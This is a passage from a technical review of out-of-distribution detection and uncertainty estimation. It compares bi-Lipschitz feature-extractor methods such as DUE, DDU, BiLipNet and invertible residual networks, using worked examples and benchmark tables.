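Earlier methods had also trained a feature extractor together with a Gaussian process, an approach known as deep kernel learning, but their uncertainty estimates were often poor. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace the problem to the objective. A Gaussian process is usually trained to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability it assigns to the training labels after averaging over all the functions it considers possible. The logarithm of this quantity includes the term

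−½ ln |K + s²I|,

where K contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples, s² is the noise variance and |·| is the determinant. With two examples and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k², where k is their similarity. If k = 0.5, the term is 0.14, and if k = 0.99, it is 1.96. The objective therefore rewards a feature extractor for moving training examples together, and without noise the reward has no upper limit. An ordinary Gaussian process cannot exploit this because its inputs stay where they are.

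The proof concerns the training examples, which the objective draws towards each other. It shows that the objective favours discarding differences between inputs, and a network that discards them may map unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones. The proof does not show that this happens, because unfamiliar inputs never appear in the objective.

#### Constraining every layer

DUE uses spectral normalization and residual connections to counter this pressure, and it extends the bound to batch normalization. A batch normalization layer divides each feature by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale γ, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across the features. For example, a scale of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 give a constant of 6, so DUE halves γ if the bound is 3. In ordinary trained networks, about 95% of the individual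 feature channels had constants above 1.

For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the smallest bound that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, which was about 3. This is above 1, so the proven lower bound does not apply either. They used 0.95 for the toy problems and a medical data set. They acknowledge that the steps that reduce an image's size are not bi-Lipschitz and that nothing guarantees DUE's uncertainty estimates are correct.

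DUE separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.932 for an ordinary network with the same wide residual architecture and 0.967 for an ensemble of five networks. Replacing the constrained network with an unconstrained VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, lowered the AUROC to 0.876. The ordinary residual network scored higher than that even without a Gaussian process, so the change of architecture may explain much of the drop.

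DUE also handles regression, which DUQ's class-based loss does not. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on data from about 750 participants in an infant health programme, using it to predict how much each would benefit from treatment. Sending a random 10% of cases to an expert left an average error of 0.91, while sending the 10% about which DUE was least certain left 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the corresponding errors were 1.14 and 0.76. DUE's uncertainty was useful for choosing which cases to refer, but the test included no version of DUE without the constraint, so it does not show whether the constraint helped.

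### DDU: a density model added after training

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether a constrained feature extractor needs a special output layer. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features by computing their mean and covariance in one more pass through the training data. The density of an input's features is the sum of the class densities, each weighted by how common the class is.

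DDU treats low density as epistemic uncertainty and high softmax entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the network has a single feature and two equally common classes, A and B, whose features have means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The best softmax layer for these classes gives the following results.

| Feature value | Probability of class B | Density | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
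| 0 | 0.03% | 0.20 | Familiar and clearly A |
| 2 | 50% | 0.054 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 12 | Over 99.99% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Unfamiliar |

The softmax layer is most confident about the unfamiliar input, but that input's density is far lower than that of the other two, which shows that it is unfamiliar. The ambiguous input has a lower density than the clear one. DUQ cannot reliably distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, because an ambiguous input between two centroids scores low for both classes, just as an unfamiliar input does.

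Mukhoti and colleagues use separate models for the two kinds of uncertainty because the Gaussian mixture parameters that give the most accurate class probabilities generally differ from those that give the best density estimate. Keeping the softmax layer also lets DDU calibrate its class probabilities by dividing the logits by a constant, without changing the densities.

They also explain why the softmax entropy of a single network is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, even when an ensemble detects them well. Suppose there are two classes, and one member of an ensemble gives class A a probability of 100% while another gives it 0%. Their average is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy, but each member's own prediction has an entropy of zero. The ensemble detects the input from the difference between its members' predictions, which a single network's entropy doesn't measure.

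DDU fits its Gaussians directly to the features and never uses densities in input space. Its reliance on density is consistent with the finding that bi-Lipschitz bounds protect densities much less well than distances, because that finding concerns whether a map preserves the order of densities in input space. The log density of a single Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance from its mean, where distance is measured relative to the spread of the class in each direction. DDU is therefore close to a distance-based method like DUQ, with a separate scale for each direction.

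Among single-network methods trained on CIFAR-10, DDU had the highest AUROC, averaged over 25 runs, on all three sets of unfamiliar images. One of these sets was Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
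| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

The results were much weaker on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers. DDU's AUROC was 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. Ensembles of three reached 0.555 and 0.580 when scored by how much their members disagreed, and softmax entropy was close to chance. DDU was the best of the methods tested, but it still misranked more than a third of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images.

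Fitting DDU to this many classes also takes a lot of memory. With 2,048 features, each class's covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries, so 1,000 classes require about 4.2 billion. Liu and colleagues described methods of this kind as too demanding for ImageNet, although Mukhoti and colleagues ran DDU on it.

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that the constraint is essential. As evidence, they apply the density model to VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalization. On ImageNet-O, the density model scored 0.517, below the 0.566 of a VGG-16 ensemble. This comparison removes both parts of the constraint and also changes the architecture, so it cannot show which of these changes matters. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections may provide much of the benefit even without spectral normalization.

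A different experiment used active learning, in which a model chooses the examples people label next. The best examples to label are unfamiliar ones, since labelling an ambiguous image teaches the model little. On MNIST digits, DDU needed 160 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 245 for a network that chose by softmax entropy. Ensembles of three networks needed 155 when they chose by disagreement and 185 when they chose by entropy.

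The difference was larger when ambiguous digits outnumbered clear ones by 60 to 1. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while the network that used softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. DDU also outperformed SNGP, DUQ and the density model on VGG-16, which all failed to separate unfamiliar digits from ambiguous ones.

### The same test in four sets of experiments

All four methods were tested on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, so their results can be roughly compared. Each column in the table below gives one method's AUROCs, taken from the papers that introduced or extended it.

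| Detector | DUQ (2020) | DUE (2021) | DDU (2021) | SNGP (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| DUQ | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| SNGP | not tested | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| DUE | not tested | 0.958 | not tested | not tested |
| DDU | not tested | not tested | 0.979 | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.947 |

In each set of experiments, the authors' own method scored roughly 0.01 to 0.04 higher than the next best single-network method shown. SNGP scored 0.960 in the tests by Liu and colleagues but 0.940 in both of the others, slightly above the ordinary network in the DUE experiments and slightly below it in the DDU experiments. The ensemble's score varied by 0.044 between experiments, which is more than any of the four methods improved on an ordinary network in its own experiments.

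Differences in set-up explain some of this variation. The DUQ experiments used a smaller residual network than the others. The 2022 SNGP experiments tested a version of DUQ with a Gaussian process in place of its centroids, and their ensemble had ten members, compared with five in the other experiments. Liu and colleagues used the highest softmax probability as SNGP's uncertainty score, while Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of its averaged predictions, so the two groups tested slightly different detectors.

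## Networks with both Lipschitz bounds guaranteed by construction

DUQ, SNGP and DUE do not guarantee a lower Lipschitz bound for image classifiers. Researchers have designed other networks whose lower bound provably holds whatever weights training produces. The guarantee restricts what these networks can compute, and it often reduces accuracy or increases computing time.

### Invertible residual networks

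*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) builds classifiers from residual blocks x + g(x), where every g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1. Each block then has a lower Lipschitz bound of 1 − α and is invertible, meaning that every output comes from exactly one input.

No formula gives this input directly, but rearranging y = x + g(x) into x = y − g(x) suggests a way to find it. Start with the guess x₀ = y and repeat

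xₖ₊₁ = y − g(xₖ).

The error after each step is the distance between g(xₖ) and g(x), which is at most α times the previous error, so the guesses converge to x. Suppose g(x) = 0.5 × ReLU(x) and the output is 3. The guesses 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625 approach the true input, 2. The error halves at each step and is about 0.001 after ten steps.

A lower Lipschitz bound on an invertible map is equivalent to an upper Lipschitz bound on its inverse. If a block shrinks distances by at most a factor of ten, its inverse stretches them by at most a factor of ten. In general, the inverse of a block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − α).

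Each g contains three convolutions, and spectral normalization limits the largest singular value of each convolution to c, so α is at most c³. Because power iteration can underestimate singular values, Behrmann and colleagues calculated them exactly after training and confirmed that all were below 1. In ordinary residual networks, about two-thirds of the layers had singular values above 1.

The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly when c was close to 1. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 6.7% without the constraint, 6.8% with c = 0.9 and 8.7% with c = 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the hardest data set tested, the corresponding rates were 24.0%, 24.6% and 29.5%.

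However, the guarantee at c = 0.9 is extremely weak. With 39 blocks, the number given in the paper's appendix, the lower bound is (1 − 0.9³)³⁹ ≈ 10⁻²². With c = 0.5, it is about 0.005. Both figures leave out the normalization layers between the blocks, which change the bounds by rescaling each channel by a learned amount.

A block's output must have as many dimensions as its input. Behrmann and colleagues added 13 channels of zeros to the three colour channels, which raised the number of dimensions from 3,072 to 16,384 without changing any distance. To shrink an image's width and height, the network moves the four pixels of each 2 × 2 square into separate channels, which loses no information. After the last block, it averages the 16,384 values down to 256 features for the output layer. The lower bound no longer holds after this step, so a detector would have to use all 16,384 values to keep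 the guarantee.

The blocks also cannot turn a shape into its mirror image, so in one dimension they cannot represent y = −x. This matters little for detection, because a mirror image has the same distances as the original. Padding the input with zeros removes the restriction, because the added dimension gives room to turn the shape over.

Training took 0.5 seconds per batch of 128 images, compared with 0.2 without spectral normalization. Recovering an image takes 5 to 20 iterations, each requiring about as much computation as a forward pass, but a detector that uses only the features doesn't have to compute the inverse. This computation matters more for methods that reconstruct inputs during training. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) describes one that computes the inverse at every training step, usually with 50 to 100 iterations,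 although 10 to 20 are enough in most cases.

### Exploding inverses

A network can be invertible in theory but not on a computer, as Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed. The problem is worst in affine coupling blocks, which are the building blocks of Glow, a model that generates images. Such a block splits its input into two parts, leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with

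s(x₁) · x₂ + t(x₁),

where s and t are small networks. The inverse subtracts t(x₁) and divides by s(x₁), which works as long as s(x₁) is not zero. But s(x₁) can be very close to zero.

Suppose s = 0.1 and t = 0.123 in every block, and two inputs differ only in x₂, which is 1 for one and 2 for the other. After ten blocks, the difference has shrunk to 10⁻¹⁰ and both values are about 0.137. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent differences much below 10⁻⁸ between numbers of that size, so rounding gives both inputs the same features, causing feature collapse even though the network is one-to-one in theory.

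Behrmann and colleagues proved that affine blocks have no bi-Lipschitz constants that hold over the whole input space. Additive blocks, which leave out s, do have such constants.

They then passed images through a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tried to recover them. The recovery error was never infinite for CIFAR-10 images, but it was infinite for every image of random noise, 37% of texture images and 39% of Tiny ImageNet images. A Residual Flow, a generative model made of invertible residual blocks, had no infinite errors on any data set. Glow's failures were not a reliable sign that an image was out of distribution, because the model recovered images of house numbers as precisely as CIFAR-10 images.

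Classification accuracy did not reveal the problem either. A CIFAR-10 classifier made of affine blocks reached 89.1% accuracy, but it shrank small input changes in its most compressed direction by a factor of about 5 × 10¹¹. An extra loss term that penalised stretching by the network and by its inverse reduced this factor to about 10. With this term, accuracy was 89.5% and training took 1.26 times as long. But the penalty acts only around training inputs, so it provides no guarantee for unfamiliar ones.

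Invertibility alone is therefore not enough for OOD detection, and the size of the lower bound matters. A bound of 10⁻²² would not rule out collapse through rounding, so the Residual Flow's worst-case bound may not explain the stability observed in experiments.

### Both bounds from a convex function

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks*, set both bounds for the whole network at once, which avoids multiplying bounds across blocks. Their bi-Lipschitz neural network (BLNN) starts from a convex function G, whose graph never curves downwards. A neural network computes a convex function if certain weights are non-negative and its activation functions are convex and never decrease.

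Let b = L₂ − L₁ be the gap between the desired bounds. The construction has three steps.

1. Add a quadratic term to G: F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2b).
2. For an input x, find the vector y that maximises x · y − F(y).
3. Output f(x) = y + L₁x.

Suppose L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2.5, so b = 2. In one dimension, if G is zero everywhere, the maximum of xy − G(y) − y²/4 is at y = 2x, and the output is 2.5x, which has the steepest slope allowed. If G(y) = 10y², the maximum is at y ≈ 0.05x, and the output is about 0.55x, close to the lowest slope allowed. Training changes G, but the slope stays between the two bounds for any G.

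The proof is short. At the maximum, x equals the gradient of F at y. The quadratic term ensures that, for two inputs x and x′ with maximisers y and y′,

(x − x′) · (y − y′) ≥ ‖y − y′‖²/b.

The left side is at most ‖x − x′‖ · ‖y − y′‖, so ‖y − y′‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖. Adding L₁x raises the upper bound to b + L₁ = L₂. The inequality also shows that y never moves against the direction x moves, so adding L₁x guarantees a lower bound of L₁.

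These bounds can be very tight. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained several types of network to fit a function with a sudden jump, which a network fits best by becoming as steep as its Lipschitz bound allows. With the bound set to 50, the BLNN reached 99.9% of it, while a network with spectral normalization reached 32.5%.

The main drawback is that the network must solve an optimisation problem for every input. Each training iteration takes roughly ten times the computation and memory of an ordinary network. Without a shortcut that computes the training gradient from the solution alone, it would take about ten times more computation again and a hundred times more memory.

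Stopping the optimisation early also weakens the guarantee. If each solution may be off by 0.01 and L₁ = 0.2, the proven lower bound is 0.2 − 0.02/1 = 0.18 for inputs 1 unit apart. For inputs 0.05 units apart, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. This is a minor problem for detection, which depends mostly on larger distances.

The BLNN can represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes simple maps such as a 90-degree rotation of the plane. Chaining several BLNNs relaxes this limit but multiplies their bounds. A single BLNN has as many outputs as inputs. Two BLNNs with zero padding between them can have more outputs than inputs and still keep the lower bound, but they can't keep that bound with fewer outputs than inputs.

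Setting the lower bound too high can also prevent learning. On the two moons data, accuracy reached 99.5% with L₁ = 2, but with L₁ = 5 it was between 50% and 54% at every upper bound tried.

### Tighter bounds for residual layers

In *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) kept the layered design but calculated each layer's bounds more precisely. Their BiLipNet uses layers of the form μx + H(x), where H is itself a multi-layer network. When the input to such a layer moves, the output moves at least μ times as far in that direction, which guarantees a lower bound of μ.

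Wang and colleagues use a single condition that covers all the matrices in H, whereas spectral normalization multiplies separate bounds for each matrix. They compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that ensures the weights always satisfy the condition, so ordinary training methods work. Between these layers they place orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without changing distances.

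The network's inputs and outputs must again have the same number of dimensions. It needs about 1.5 times as many parameters as a network with spectral normalization, but unlike the BLNN, it does not solve an optimisation problem in the forward pass.

To compare the two approaches, Wang and colleagues gave BiLipNet and SNGP the same guaranteed bounds. They kept c below 1 and removed batch normalization from SNGP's residual blocks. The ratios in the table apply to each of three groups of four residual layers, so a bound for the whole network would be looser.

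| c | L₂/L₁ per group | SNGP, CIFAR-10 accuracy | BiLipNet, CIFAR-10 accuracy | SNGP, CIFAR-100 accuracy | BiLipNet, CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18.6 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 26.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.65 | 494 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 million | 76.7% | 86.2% | 36.9% | 51.0% |

BiLipNet was much more accurate than SNGP at every setting, which means that much of SNGP's loss in accuracy came from the way it enforced the bounds. But even BiLipNet's best CIFAR-10 result was well below the 95.6% that DUE reached without a guaranteed lower bound. Invertible residual networks reached 93.2% with c = 0.9, but the guaranteed ratio for their 39 blocks is above 10³¹.

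BiLipNet was better calibrated than SNGP on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 0.015 at c = 0.65 compared with 0.058. On CIFAR-100 it was worse, with an ECE nearly twice SNGP's (0.225 compared with 0.117), although Wang and colleagues call the difference slight.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that no theorem establishes which functions a BiLipNet can represent. Tests of its tightness have given conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found it much tighter than spectral normalization when fitting a jump, while Kinoshita and Toyoizumi found that it reached only 6.8% of a limit of 50. However, they left out the orthogonal layers, which may have affected their result.

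### A penalty on both singular values

Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, constrain the smallest singular value of each weight matrix as well as the largest, but with a penalty that encourages the bounds without guaranteeing them. For limits λ₁ and λ₂, each matrix adds

max(0, λ₁ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ₂)²

to the loss. With limits of 0.5 and 2, a matrix whose singular values range from 0.3 to 2.5 adds 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.

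Even a penalty of zero does not ensure a lower bound if a layer reduces the number of dimensions. For example, the only singular value of the matrix with the single row (1, 0) is 1, but the matrix discards the second coordinate. Venkataramanan and Denzler allow such layers and describe the features as low-dimensional. They acknowledge that the approximate constraint sometimes leaves the model overconfident.

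Their model is a neural process, which makes predictions from a set of labelled examples. It gives each example a weight that falls with its distance from the input in feature space. The formula divides the weights by their total, so they always sum to 1. If there are only two examples and they are equally far from the input, each gets a weight of 0.5, whether they are 1 unit away or 1,000. The weights therefore can't all approach zero for an unfamiliar input, though the researchers expect this to happen and make the model uncertain.

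The penalty nevertheless improved detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar, the AUPR was 0.810 for an ordinary classifier and 0.879 for the neural process without any constraint. A two-sided gradient penalty raised the neural process to 0.889, a spectral norm constraint to 0.897, and the penalty on both singular values to 0.906. The image network was a VGG-16, which has no residual connections to supply a lower bound, so the last result suggests that discouraging small singular values helps a little. The model took 6.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary classifier. The hardest data set it was trained on was CIFAR-100.

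### Whether exact bounds improve detection

None of these experiments shows that networks with exact bounds detect unfamiliar inputs better than networks with approximate ones. Showing that would require training the same network twice with the same intended bounds, once with the bounds guaranteed and once with them only encouraged. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi came closest by replacing DUQ's gradient penalty and feature extractor with a BLNN. They trained both versions on images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested them on handwritten digits (MNIST) and printed letters (NotMNIST). The table gives averages over five runs.

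| Image size | Method | Accuracy | AUROC, digits | AUROC, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | DUQ | 85.6% | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| 14 × 14 | DUQ with BLNN | 86.0% | 0.876 | 0.960 |
| 28 × 28 | DUQ | 88.9% | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| 28 × 28 | DUQ with BLNN | 89.9% | 0.896 | 0.964 |

Only the feature extractor for the smaller images had a guaranteed positive lower bound. It turned 196 pixel values into 256 features using two BLNNs, each with L₁ = 0.2 and L₂ = 0.6 if both used the reported settings. Together they would guarantee a lower bound of 0.04 and an upper bound of 0.36. But DUQ reduces the 256 features to 100 numbers before measuring the distance to each centroid, so the guarantee does not extend to the uncertainty score. Letter detection improved greatly, but the difference for digits was much smaller than the variation between runs.

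For the full-size images, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi set L₁ to 0 and kept only 50 of the 784 outputs, which rules out a positive lower bound. The BLNN still improved detection of both digits and letters, so the gain must come from something other than a lower bound, such as the different architecture or the tight upper bound. The DUQ baseline was also weak, since DUQ's developers had reported an AUROC of 0.955 on the same digit task.

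Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tried combining DUQ with BiLipNet but found no settings that made the combination competitive. Wang and colleagues tested detection on two moons, where BiLipNet separated unfamiliar points from the training data at c = 0.1 but SNGP did not fully separate them. Both networks had the same guaranteed bounds, so this result shows the value of a more flexible network rather than of an exact bound.

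For CIFAR-10, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi placed a convolutional BLNN in front of an ordinary DUQ network. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.83 to 0.89, still below the 0.927 that DUQ's developers had reported. The DUQ network had no guaranteed lower Lipschitz bound, so it could still discard differences between inputs that the BLNN had preserved.

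## Experiments on whether preserved distance causes the improvement

Networks with constrained features often detect unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary ones, but preserved distance may not be the reason. Spectral normalization also limits how closely a network can fit noise in its training data, and a more accurate network may give better uncertainty estimates even if its features don't preserve distance. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to measure how well the features preserve distance, compare the constraint with another way of preventing overfitting, and check the uncertainty estimates against correct values. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment on tabular data, using networks that predict a number.

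### Data with a known correct uncertainty

Real data sets don't include correct values for epistemic uncertainty, so Wizgall and colleagues built data sets for which they could calculate these values. They took the inputs from 13 real tabular data sets, on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and wine, and replaced the numbers to be predicted with artificial ones.

1. They chose a prior, a probability distribution over functions that describes which functions are plausible before anyone sees data.
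2. They drew one function from the prior and treated it as the truth.
3. They evaluated this function at the training inputs and added noise of a known variance.
4. They used Bayes' rule to work out which functions remained plausible given the noisy training data, and drew 1,000 of them.

The spread of these 1,000 functions at a new input measures how uncertain the true value remains given the training data. Because the true function came from the same prior, the calculation is correct apart from sampling error. As a check, the middle 90% of the sampled values contained the true value about 90% of the time.

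For a model that predicts the value a, the epistemic uncertainty is then

variance of the plausible functions + (a − mean of the plausible functions)².

The first term depends only on the data and the prior. The second measures how far the model is from the best available prediction. If the plausible functions have a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.4 at some input, a model that predicts 5 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.4, and one that predicts 6 has 1.4. Wizgall and colleagues call the sum of the two terms the posterior excess risk. The aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the added noise.

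The experiments used three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of 200 decision trees, and small neural networks. Combining these with four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing training inputs gave 312 kinds of task, each repeated ten times. Each method's score was the rank correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the true values. The score is 1 if the method ranks the inputs correctly from least to most uncertain, and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one.

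A version of SNGP adapted to regression scored 0.65 for epistemic uncertainty, close to the best score of 0.69. Deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on a network's features but does not constrain them, scored 0.38. However, the two methods also differ in their output layers, and deep kernel learning reduced its inputs to between two and eight features. It also used the training objective that van Amersfoort and colleagues had found to favour collapse. The other two methods in the top three were Gaussian processes applied directly to the inputs, so they had no feature extractor that could lose distances.

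### Spectral normalization against weight decay

To isolate the effect of the constraint, Wizgall and colleagues trained three versions each of eight methods built on the same kind of residual network. The first version had no constraint. The second used spectral normalization on every layer of the feature extractor, with a bound between 0.5 and 3. The third used strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training and is a standard way to prevent overfitting. They tuned each version separately and compared them on 195 tasks.

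Spectral normalization did not guarantee a lower Lipschitz bound for these networks, even when the bound on each layer was below 1, because they apply ReLU after each residual sum. If a block shifts feature values of 1 and 3 down by 5, for example, both become 0. Wizgall and colleagues therefore measured distance preservation directly. They drew 20,000 random pairs of test inputs, kept the closest quarter, and computed the rank correlation between the pairs' distances in input space and in feature space. A score of 1 means that pairs farther apart in input space are always farther apart in feature space. The score depends only on the order of the distances, so shrinking every distance a thousandfold would not change it.

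Spectral normalization raised this score by 0.21 on average, and strong weight decay by only 0.01. Its effect on the uncertainty estimates depended on how each method produces them:

- The Laplace method treats the output weights as uncertain and computes a variance from the features, much as SNGP does. A function-space variant uses a prior over functions instead of one over weights.
- Error prediction (DEUP) trains a second network to predict the first one's errors.
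- Evidential regression trains one network to output its own uncertainty.
- SWAG and dropout measure how much predictions vary when the weights change or when random units are switched off.
- The two ensembles measure disagreement between ten networks. In the bagged ensemble, each network trains on a different sample of the data.

The table shows changes from the plain version. SN stands for spectral normalization and WD for weight decay. The last two columns give squared prediction error divided by the plain version's.

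| Method | Preservation, SN | Correlation with excess risk, SN | Same, WD | Correlation with variance, SN | Same, WD | Error, SN | Error, WD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.17 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.03 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.16 | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.04 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Error prediction | +0.35 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.26 | +0.02 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Evidential regression | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.04 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
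| SWAG | +0.24 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Dropout | +0.24 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Bagged ensemble | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Spectral normalization improved the first four methods, which estimate uncertainty from a single network's features. Weight decay increased their correlation with excess risk by at most about half as much. Dropout and the deep ensemble barely changed, although their features also preserved distance better. They estimate uncertainty from disagreement, and several networks can preserve distance well and still agree about an unfamiliar input. SWAG got worse. The bagged ensemble also got slightly worse, but weight decay had about the same effect, so the decline was not specific to spectral normalization.

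Weight decay is an imperfect control because it reduced prediction error much less than spectral normalization did, and greater accuracy alone can raise the correlation with excess risk. The true excess risk includes the model's own error. As that error shrinks, the excess risk approaches the variance of the plausible functions, which every method tracked more closely. The correlation with this variance is a cleaner test because the model's predictions do not affect the variance. This correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.26 for the first four methods with spectral normalization, and by 0.02 to 0.04 with weight decay.

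### Whether preservation explains the gains

Wizgall and colleagues next used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step. If spectral normalization works only by preserving distance, two networks with the same rise in distance preservation should improve equally, whether they used spectral normalization or weight decay. They used a regression to predict the change in each method's correlation with the true variance from the changes in distance preservation, prediction error, and network depth, along with the data set and whether the network used spectral normalization.

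The results for both Laplace methods fit the explanation that preserved distance causes the improvement. A one-standard-deviation rise in distance preservation went with an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations for the ordinary Laplace method and 0.51 for the function-space variant. Once the regression accounted for preservation and the other changes, spectral normalization had almost no remaining effect (0.00 and −0.08). Lower prediction error also helped (0.30 and 0.26 standard deviations).

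Preservation changed much more with spectral normalization than with weight decay, so the effect of preservation is difficult to separate from the effect of the regularization method in one regression. Wizgall and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the networks with spectral normalization. Tasks with a larger rise in preservation again showed a larger improvement, by 0.44 standard deviations for the ordinary Laplace method and 0.64 for the function-space variant.

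Error prediction and evidential regression showed no such relation. Error prediction had the largest average rise in preservation and the largest average improvement, but the tasks on which preservation rose most were not the ones on which the estimates improved most, so the averages are weak evidence that one caused the other. Both methods' prediction errors fell by more than half, which might explain their improvement, but the experiment does not establish this.

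Comparing networks of different depths gives further evidence that preserving distance helps the Laplace methods. Deeper plain networks preserved distance less well, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between depth and preservation. Spectral normalization restored more of this loss in deeper networks, and the two Laplace methods also improved more there.

These analyses do not prove that preservation caused the gains. Wizgall and colleagues decided which networks used the constraint, but they did not set the amount of preservation directly, so something else that varied between tasks could have affected both preservation and the quality of the estimates. Automatic tuning also chose deeper networks when spectral normalization was available (an average of 2.6 residual blocks instead of 1.4 for the function-space variant). A stronger test would set preservation to several levels while holding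 accuracy and architecture fixed.

### Red and white wine

In a separate test, Wizgall and colleagues examined what preserved distance can detect. They trained the methods on white wines, each described by eleven chemical measurements, and used the models' epistemic uncertainty to distinguish red wines from white wines not used in training. For comparison, they computed each wine's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the wine lies from the centre of the training data, adjusting for the spread and correlation of the measurements.

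Most red wines lie far from the white ones, so distance alone separates them almost perfectly. To remove this advantage, Wizgall and colleagues sorted the wines into 20 groups by Mahalanobis distance and kept equal numbers of red and white wines in each. This left an average of 134 wines of each colour, with the red wines being those closest to the training data and the white wines those farthest from its centre. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 15 runs.

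| Score | All wines | Matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Mean distance to the ten nearest training wines | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Laplace with spectral normalization | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on labelled red and white wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

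Spectral normalization helped the Laplace method in both tests, but with all the wines it only raised the method's score to that of the plain Mahalanobis distance. The constraint recovered information that the network had lost without it, but a simple calculation on the inputs already provides that information. SNGP scored slightly below the Mahalanobis distance with all the wines and roughly the same with matched distances. Only the two ensembles clearly outscored both distance measures in the matched test.

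The matched red wines stand out by their combinations of measurements, with much less total sulfur dioxide, higher acidity and a higher pH than the white wines. The classifier's score of 0.954 shows that the measurements still distinguish the two colours, but it was trained on labelled red wines, so an uncertainty estimate should not be expected to match it. For the tasks with a Gaussian process prior, Wizgall and colleagues could compute the true variance, and therefore the score of a perfect estimate. The true variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the white ones, but separated them with an AUROC of only 0.643. The deep ensemble scored 0.645 on the same tasks.

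SNGP did not detect this difference. Its typical uncertainty for the matched red wines was 0.85 times that for the white wines. Within the white-wine data, however, its estimates followed the true variance more closely than the ensemble's did, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.37 respectively after adjustment for Mahalanobis distance. A method can therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty well near its training data and still fail to detect a particular kind of unfamiliar input.

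The methods' ranking in the wine test had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their ranking in the main benchmark when all the wines were included, but only 0.28 when distances were matched. The matched sets were small, and Wizgall and colleagues caution that a single pair of data sets "illustrates rather than establishes" how detection relates to the quality of uncertainty estimates.

### Why images are a harder case

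The artificial data favour methods that preserve distance. Under all three priors, inputs close together tend to have similar true values, so a training example provides more information about nearby inputs than distant ones. Distance between inputs is therefore informative about the true uncertainty. Pixel distance between images is much less informative, as the example of the brightened handwritten 1 showed.

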